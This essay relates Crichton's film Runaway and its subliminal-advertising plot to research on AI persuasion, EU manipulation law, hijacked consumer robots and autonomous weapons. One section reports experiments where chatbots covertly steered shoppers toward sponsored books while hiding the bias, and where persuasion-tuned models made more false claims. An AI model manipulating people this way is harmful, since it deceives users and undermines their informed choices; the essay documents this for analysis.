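That was a small online study in which participants used their own computers, so the researchers could not control the timing exactly. *Short- and Long-Term Effects of Conscious, Minimally Conscious and Unconscious Brand Logos* notes that the whole field has difficulty proving that people did not see the message. Even at face value, the results show a much weaker effect than that of LOOKER. A hidden word may tip a thirsty person toward one brand of tea, but there is no sign that it can make someone buy something they don't want, let alone decide a presidential election.

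### Persuasion by computer

Computers have become good at persuasion by a different method. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) describe experiments in which 76,977 British adults discussed politics with one of 19 AI models. Each person rated a political statement from 0 to 100, chatted with a model trying to change their mind, and rated the statement again. The researchers gave the models different instructions and compared the results with a control group. A model told simply to be as persuasive as possible moved opinion by 8.3 points on average, while one told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved it by 10.6.

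Tailoring, the method Long is proudest of, had surprisingly little effect. Giving a model information about the person it was talking to added less than half a point on average. The number of factual claims the model made mattered much more, though not all of them were true. When the researchers told one version of OpenAI's GPT-4o to rely on information, its share of accurate claims fell from 78 to 62 percent.

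A follow-up, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared AI models with 56 elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, who helped choose the issues and were paid to prepare. The debaters shifted opinion by 8.3 points, and the AI models shifted it by 4.6 points more. The models' replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, whereas a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited a model to human length and speed, its claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12 and its advantage over the debaters disappeared.

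Reston's viewers don't need to understand his commercials, while these systems work by giving people a great deal to read. The effect also fades. A shift of 12.9 points had shrunk to 1.9 when the researchers contacted the volunteers again five to ten months later. The volunteers had also typically spent 14 minutes in conversation, which few voters would do unprompted.

Researchers disagree somewhat about the mechanism. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that AI models changed political attitudes more than standard campaign advertisements did, but it linked the larger shifts to calls to action rather than to sources and numbers. Reston's goal is to get people to act, which is also different from changing their opinions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026)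 found that AI models could get people to sign real petitions and give money, but that success in changing attitudes did not predict success in changing behavior.

In these political experiments the persuasion was fairly open. Participants in the voter study that Lin and colleagues published in *Nature* in December 2025 knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). A shopping experiment comes closer to Crichton's "below the belt" advertising. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 American e-book readers to choose a book, and secretly marked one title in five, at random, as sponsored. Among people using an ordinary search page that listed sponsored books first, 22 percent chose one, about what chance would produce. Among those whose chatbot had instructions to push the sponsored books, 61 percent did,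 and fewer than a quarter of them noticed any bias.

Warning people and labeling the books "Sponsored" made little difference, since 55.5 percent still chose a sponsored book. When the chatbot was instructed to hide what it was doing, the figure fell to 41 percent, but only about 15 percent of people noticed a bias. The chatbots praised the sponsored books lavishly, but conversations that ended in a sponsored choice tended to be those in which they added caveats to the rival books or described them in a flat sentence or two. The stakes were low, because the book was free and most participants would rather have had a dollar. Still, of all this research, the study best matches what Crichton told *Advertising Age*. He was right that the persuasion would be subtle and commercially motivated, but he expected it to happen on television.

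### What European law forbids

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones, but only if they meet three conditions. The technique must aim at, or result in, a material distortion of people's behavior by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and it must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. According to the Act's preamble, common and lawful advertising practices do not in themselves count as harmful manipulation.

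Reston's commercials would meet every condition except perhaps the last, which would depend on what he was selling. Hypnotizing a country into electing his candidate is surely harmful, but selling someone one unwanted bottle of perfume is hard to call harmful. An older EU broadcasting rule would still prohibit the perfume commercial, because it forbids subliminal techniques in television advertising even if they do no harm. That rule does not cover a chatbot that steers someone toward a seven-dollar book, and the harm is probably too small for the AI Act to apply. EU consumer law requires online sellers to disclose paid placement in search results, but in Salvi and colleagues' experiment, disclosure hardly changed what people chose.

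## Faulty robots, reprogrammed robots and smart weapons in Runaway

Some of the machines that harm people in *Runaway* have simply malfunctioned. Luther has secretly altered others so that they attack people. He has also built devices only to kill, such as his bullets and robot spiders.

None of these machines has aims of its own. Nothing in *Runaway* resembles Skynet, the military computer system in the *Terminator* films that becomes conscious and sets out to exterminate humanity. Flynn finds the machines' lack of aims the most interesting thing about the film. He writes that its robots have neither the innate goodness of the droids in *Star Wars* nor the "demonic volition" of the computer in *Demon Seed*.

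### A police squad for broken machines

Ramsay's first call in the film is about a model 7799, a farm robot that removes pests from crops and has gone berserk in a field. He and Thompson fly out by helicopter to shut it off. In *You need to watch the most prophetic sci-fi thriller on Amazon Prime*, Grossman mentions another typical job, at a construction site where robots keep dropping things.

The work has little prestige. Den of Geek compares it to directing traffic, and Digital Trends' *Runaway at 40* (2024) calls Ramsay "kind of a glorified repairman", though he doesn't repair anything. He joined the squad because his fear of heights had ended his career in the regular police.

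The squad is one of the best ideas in the film. Seibold (2026) points out in *Before Jurassic Park, Michael Crichton Wrote A Cheesy '80s Sci-Fi Movie* that robots are in common use but still unreliable enough to need special police. People in the film evidently think the robots are worth the trouble, much as real cities employ traffic police instead of getting rid of cars. Ramsay accepts this too, telling Thompson that people don't work right, and that people make machines, "so why should machines be perfect?"

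Real societies have mostly left faulty robots to courts and regulators. In 1979 an industrial robot struck and killed Robert Williams, a worker at a Ford plant in Michigan, and in 1983 a jury awarded his family $10 million. After a driverless Cruise taxi dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco in 2023, California suspended the company's driverless permits. A lawsuit or suspension can make a manufacturer fix every machine of the same type, whereas Ramsay's squad stops one robot at a time.

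Until the first robot homicide, the squad only had to know how to stop a robot. Now it also has to find out whether somebody made the robot kill. Because everyone expects robots to break down, a murderer can pass off a killing as a malfunction. Luther seems to have counted on this, since his chip destroys itself when the police start to examine it.

### Luther's chip

The killer is a model 912 household robot. It has stabbed a mother and her sister with a kitchen knife and got hold of a .357 Magnum, and a baby is still in the house. The police send in a flying camera called a "floater", and the robot shoots it down. Ramsay follows, wearing a protective suit and carrying a laser gun. According to RetroZap, a television reporter then sends her cameraman in after him for exclusive pictures, and the robot kills the cameraman before Ramsay can stop it.

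Sergeant Marvin James, Ramsay's colleague, opens the robot and finds a non-standard chip with a red stripe. The chip explodes before he can study it. Ramsay returns to the house and watches the house's recorded video, which shows Luther at the door, claiming to be from Acme Robot Repair. James says the chip can turn any domestic computer "into a killing machine". Luther plans to sell such chips to the highest bidders, including terrorists and the Mafia.

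The chip overrides the safety features of a robot that already has arms, access to the kitchen and a family used to having it around. Luther only has to change a machine that somebody else has designed, built and delivered, which makes the idea more plausible than his bullets.

Researchers have since found serious security flaws in real consumer robots. In 2024 Dennis Giese and a colleague showed that outsiders could take over vacuum cleaners and lawn mowers made by the Chinese company Ecovacs. That year, strangers took control of Ecovacs vacuum cleaners in several American cities and shouted racist abuse through the speakers. In 2025 other researchers disclosed a flaw that let an attacker take control of walking robots made by Unitree, another Chinese company. These incidents fall far short of murder, but they show that someone can turn a household robot against its owner, as Crichton imagined.

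Crichton was less accurate about the method. Luther has to visit the house in disguise and install a part, whereas the people who hijacked the vacuum cleaners did it remotely. Much of the plot also depends on there being only one set of templates for making the chips, which Jackie Rogers can steal and divide. Malicious software can be copied, so if Luther had used it, he would not have needed to kill Jackie or kidnap a child to recover what she stole.

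Another scene leaves the cause of an attack unclear. Ramsay first meets Jackie when a model 577 office robot is attacking her at Vectrocon, the company where the police are looking for Luther. Moria Reviews objects that if the robot has malfunctioned, Ramsay's arrival is an enormous coincidence, but if Luther sent it, he is trying to kill her before she has delivered his chips. Sabotage seems likelier, since Luther is killing off everyone involved in the project, but it would mean he was careless about losing the chips. The scene is probably just loosely plotted. Still, a real investigator would face the same difficulty, because a sabotaged robot and a faulty one can behave identically.

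### The Exocet and the microprocessor in the gun

Crichton said that the film was about smart weapons entering civilian life, and gave the Exocet, a French anti-ship missile, as an example. On the *Runaway* page of his official website, he says that the pilot who sank "the battleship Sheffield" in the Falklands War "never even saw the target" and fired over the horizon.

HMS *Sheffield* was a destroyer, not a battleship, but Crichton was right about the main point. Argentine naval pilots found the British ship on radar on May 4, 1982, and fired from many miles away. An Exocet flies toward the position the pilot gives it, then uses its own radar to find a ship there. The attack killed 20 of the crew, and *Sheffield* sank six days later.

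A second attack showed that a missile that does the last part of the searching itself may hit something other than the target its pilot chose. On May 25, Argentine pilots fired Exocets at what they took to be a major British warship, and hit the container ship *Atlantic Conveyor*. The usual explanation is that a British warship's decoys drew the missiles away and they then found the merchant ship.

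Two American companies have since given partial answers to Crichton's question about microprocessors in guns. In 2013 TrackingPoint began selling civilians a rifle with a computerized sight. The shooter marks a target and holds the trigger, and the rifle fires only when the aim is right. This is close to what worried Crichton, though the rifle uses ordinary bullets. Biofire later brought out a pistol that unlocks when it recognizes its owner's fingerprint or face, so a thief would find it harder to use.

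### Which of Luther's weapons are autonomous?

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Luther's bullets are smart weapons but not autonomous ones, because he chooses whom each should kill. Each bullet follows one person's heat pattern, and The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction describes them as "personalized to their targets". On the skyscraper, Ramsay switches on the construction machinery, and its heat makes the bullets miss. The Royal Navy tried to defeat the Exocets in much the same way. The scene is good, but a bullet that can distinguish one person from another should also be able to distinguish Ramsay from a machine.

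The bombs are smart weapons too. They look like toy cars, race along the road and, according to Film Stories' *Runaway* article, attach by magnet to the underside of a vehicle before exploding. Luther sends them after the police convoy that is moving Jackie. They home in on a bug he has hidden in her bag, so the police save her by throwing the bag out of the window. RetroZap calls them remote-controlled, but throwing out the bag would hardly have helped if Luther had been steering them by hand.

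The spiders are harder to classify. They crawl under doors, leap on people, inject acid and explode. Den of Geek describes Luther using them to assassinate people remotely, while Film Stories calls them "seemingly autonomous". Both descriptions can be right, depending on what Luther orders the spiders to do. When he sends one to kill an accomplice, he has chosen the victim, and the spider is a smart weapon. At the skyscraper, he sets several to wait at the bottom of the elevator and kill whoever comes down first. There they are autonomous weapons, because he has chosen a place and a rule but not a person.

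The altered household robot is also autonomous in this sense, though its manufacturer built it to do housework. Luther's chip makes it attack people, but he does not seem to choose the victims. For example, he could hardly have planned the death of a cameraman who came in to film for the evening news.

### The spiders obey

Ramsay's son, Bobby, comes down in the elevator first, and Thompson helps him stay out of the spiders' reach. Ramsay and Luther then fight on the elevator. It stops abruptly and throws Luther to the ground among the spiders, which swarm over him and inject him repeatedly.

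The spiders are working correctly, and nobody has tampered with them. Luther ordered them to kill whoever came down, and they do. His mistake was to make no exception for himself, presumably because he never expected to be at the bottom before they had finished. A land mine can similarly kill the soldier who laid it, because it doesn't distinguish him from anyone else.

The ending is therefore better than a simple case of the villain's machines turning on him. The spiders have no fault and don't recognize Luther, so the kind of inspection that might catch a faulty farm robot, or a chip with a red stripe, would not have saved him. He would have needed to give the spiders a better order or have a way to call them off.

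### The estate's list

Crichton's estate has published a list of devices in *Runaway* that it says became available only decades later. The list includes a camera drone, a household robot, a tablet computer, a robot security guard and a guided bullet, and pairs them with news headlines from 2010 to 2015. The entry for the guided bullet mistakenly repeats the headline about security guards, so the list offers no evidence that guided bullets became available.

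The introduction to the list also contains two errors about the history of computers. According to the introduction, the Macintosh did not appear until after the film's release, but Apple launched it in January 1984, four months before Crichton started shooting and almost eleven months before *Runaway* opened. The second error is the claim that no computer had a graphical interface when he wrote the script in the early 1980s, since Xerox had been selling one since 1981.

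Some of the devices on the list were not entirely new. Israel flew small unmanned aircraft with television cameras over Lebanon in 1982, and hobbyists could buy simple home robots before the film came out. Crichton's contribution was to show such machines in everyday use by police and families. The floater, which hovers on small rotors and enters a house ahead of the officers, was a good guess about how police would use drones.

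Lois, the robot that cooks for Ramsay and looks after Bobby, has proved a less accurate prediction. Digital Trends wrote in 2024 that no real robot was anywhere near as capable. The company 1X has since taken orders for a humanoid household robot, but it planned to have remote human operators help with unfamiliar chores. Grossman also mentions a near miss, the film's self-driving cars, which have a robot chauffeur in the driver's seat.

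The guided bullet was the riskiest prediction, because it meant shrinking a heat-seeking missile, a technology that had existed since the 1950s, to fit a handgun. Grossman names the closest real equivalent as the American military's Extreme Accuracy Tasked Ordnance, or EXACTO, a rifle round that can maneuver in the air. In tests that the Pentagon's research agency announced in 2015, EXACTO rounds hit moving targets, even when a novice was shooting. Crichton was right that a bullet could change course, but his prediction that it could recognize its victim has not come true so far. An EXACTO round steers toward whatever the shooter keeps in the sight and can't identify the person there.

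### Small armed drones

A small drone carrying explosives can now do much of what Luther wanted his bullets to do. It is far slower than a bullet, but it can follow a person around a corner or into a building. Russia and Ukraine have used enormous numbers of these drones. A human pilot usually steers the drone by watching video from its camera.

Drones vary in how much they can do without an operator. UNN's Ukrainian news report *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* ("Without GPS and constant communication", 2026) explains that AI helps drones and missiles navigate, recognize targets and correct their course when the enemy is jamming signals, but cannot yet fully replace the operator. A drone that can finish an attack alone after a pilot has picked the target is a smart weapon, like the bullets in *Runaway*.

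Other reporting suggests that the operator's role is shrinking. In *«Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора»* ("Found it, hit it. Now without an operator"), a report for Radio Svoboda, Vasyl Martyshchenko quotes someone delighted that the AI can see a target a kilometer away when "you" may not see it at all. Crichton had said almost the same about the Exocet pilot, but less cheerfully. Kakissis (2026), in *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war*, reports President Volodymyr Zelenskyy's warning that AI could be leading battlefield decisions as soon as 2027.

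Fully autonomous attacks still appear to be uncommon. According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), activists say drones that can strike independently have been used in a few conflict zones but are not yet widespread. The activists want a ban, so they have little reason to understate how much these drones are used. Outsiders can rarely check such claims, however, because the wreckage may look the same whether the drone chose its own target or a pilot guided it.

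### Armies, not a lone criminal

*Runaway* was most wrong about who would develop these weapons. Luther started at a defense contractor, where he worked on a program that let robots pick out people by their heat and tell them apart. But with his colleagues dead, he is the only source of the technology, so the police can end the danger by stopping one man. There is very little in the film about the army that was presumably going to buy his work.

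In reality, governments have paid for most of the development and done most of the killing. The war in Ukraine is speeding up a race to build fully autonomous drones (McAuliffe, 2026), and in October 2026 the Pentagon set up an Autonomous Warfare Command (Stanciuc, 2026). Police have adopted such methods too. In 2016 the Dallas police used a remote-controlled robot carrying an explosive to kill a gunman who had shot five officers dead.

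Crichton also expected military technology to move into civilian life, but much technology has moved the other way. Many of the small attack drones in Ukraine descend from hobbyists' racing drones and use cheap commercial parts. He was partly right about criminals. Mexican drug cartels have dropped explosives from drones, but they didn't need a renegade genius to supply them because they could adapt models that anyone can buy.

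### The Geneva talks

Countries have discussed rules for autonomous weapons for more than a decade, mostly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member countries. Its review conference in Geneva in November 2026 was supposed to settle whether to start negotiating a binding agreement. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that nearly 100 countries favored starting negotiations. But the convention works by consensus, so any member can block a decision.

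Russia blocked the agenda on the first day, and the United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. Stanciuc reports that, according to two EU diplomats, Britain, Israel, Japan, South Korea and Turkey also resisted binding rules. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the wording changed on the last night. At about two in the morning, under the draft, countries were still to "negotiate" an instrument that would include "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, after Russian objections, they were only to "elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions.

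A group of government experts will now work on the text and report in 2028. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the result "a significant step forward". The International Committee of the Red Cross, which had wanted negotiations to begin at once (ICRC, 2026), regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. Løvold, who works for an organization that campaigns for a treaty, dismisses the outcome as "a non-committal process" and thinks countries serious about rules should pursue them elsewhere. The members' agreement to draft something supports the Swiss view, but it leaves open whether the result will bind anyone, and Russia and the United States can each still veto a binding version in 2028.

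Even a strong treaty would do little to stop a man like Luther, who is already breaking the laws against murder. But it could limit how many such weapons armies order and deploy, leaving fewer for someone like him to steal or copy.
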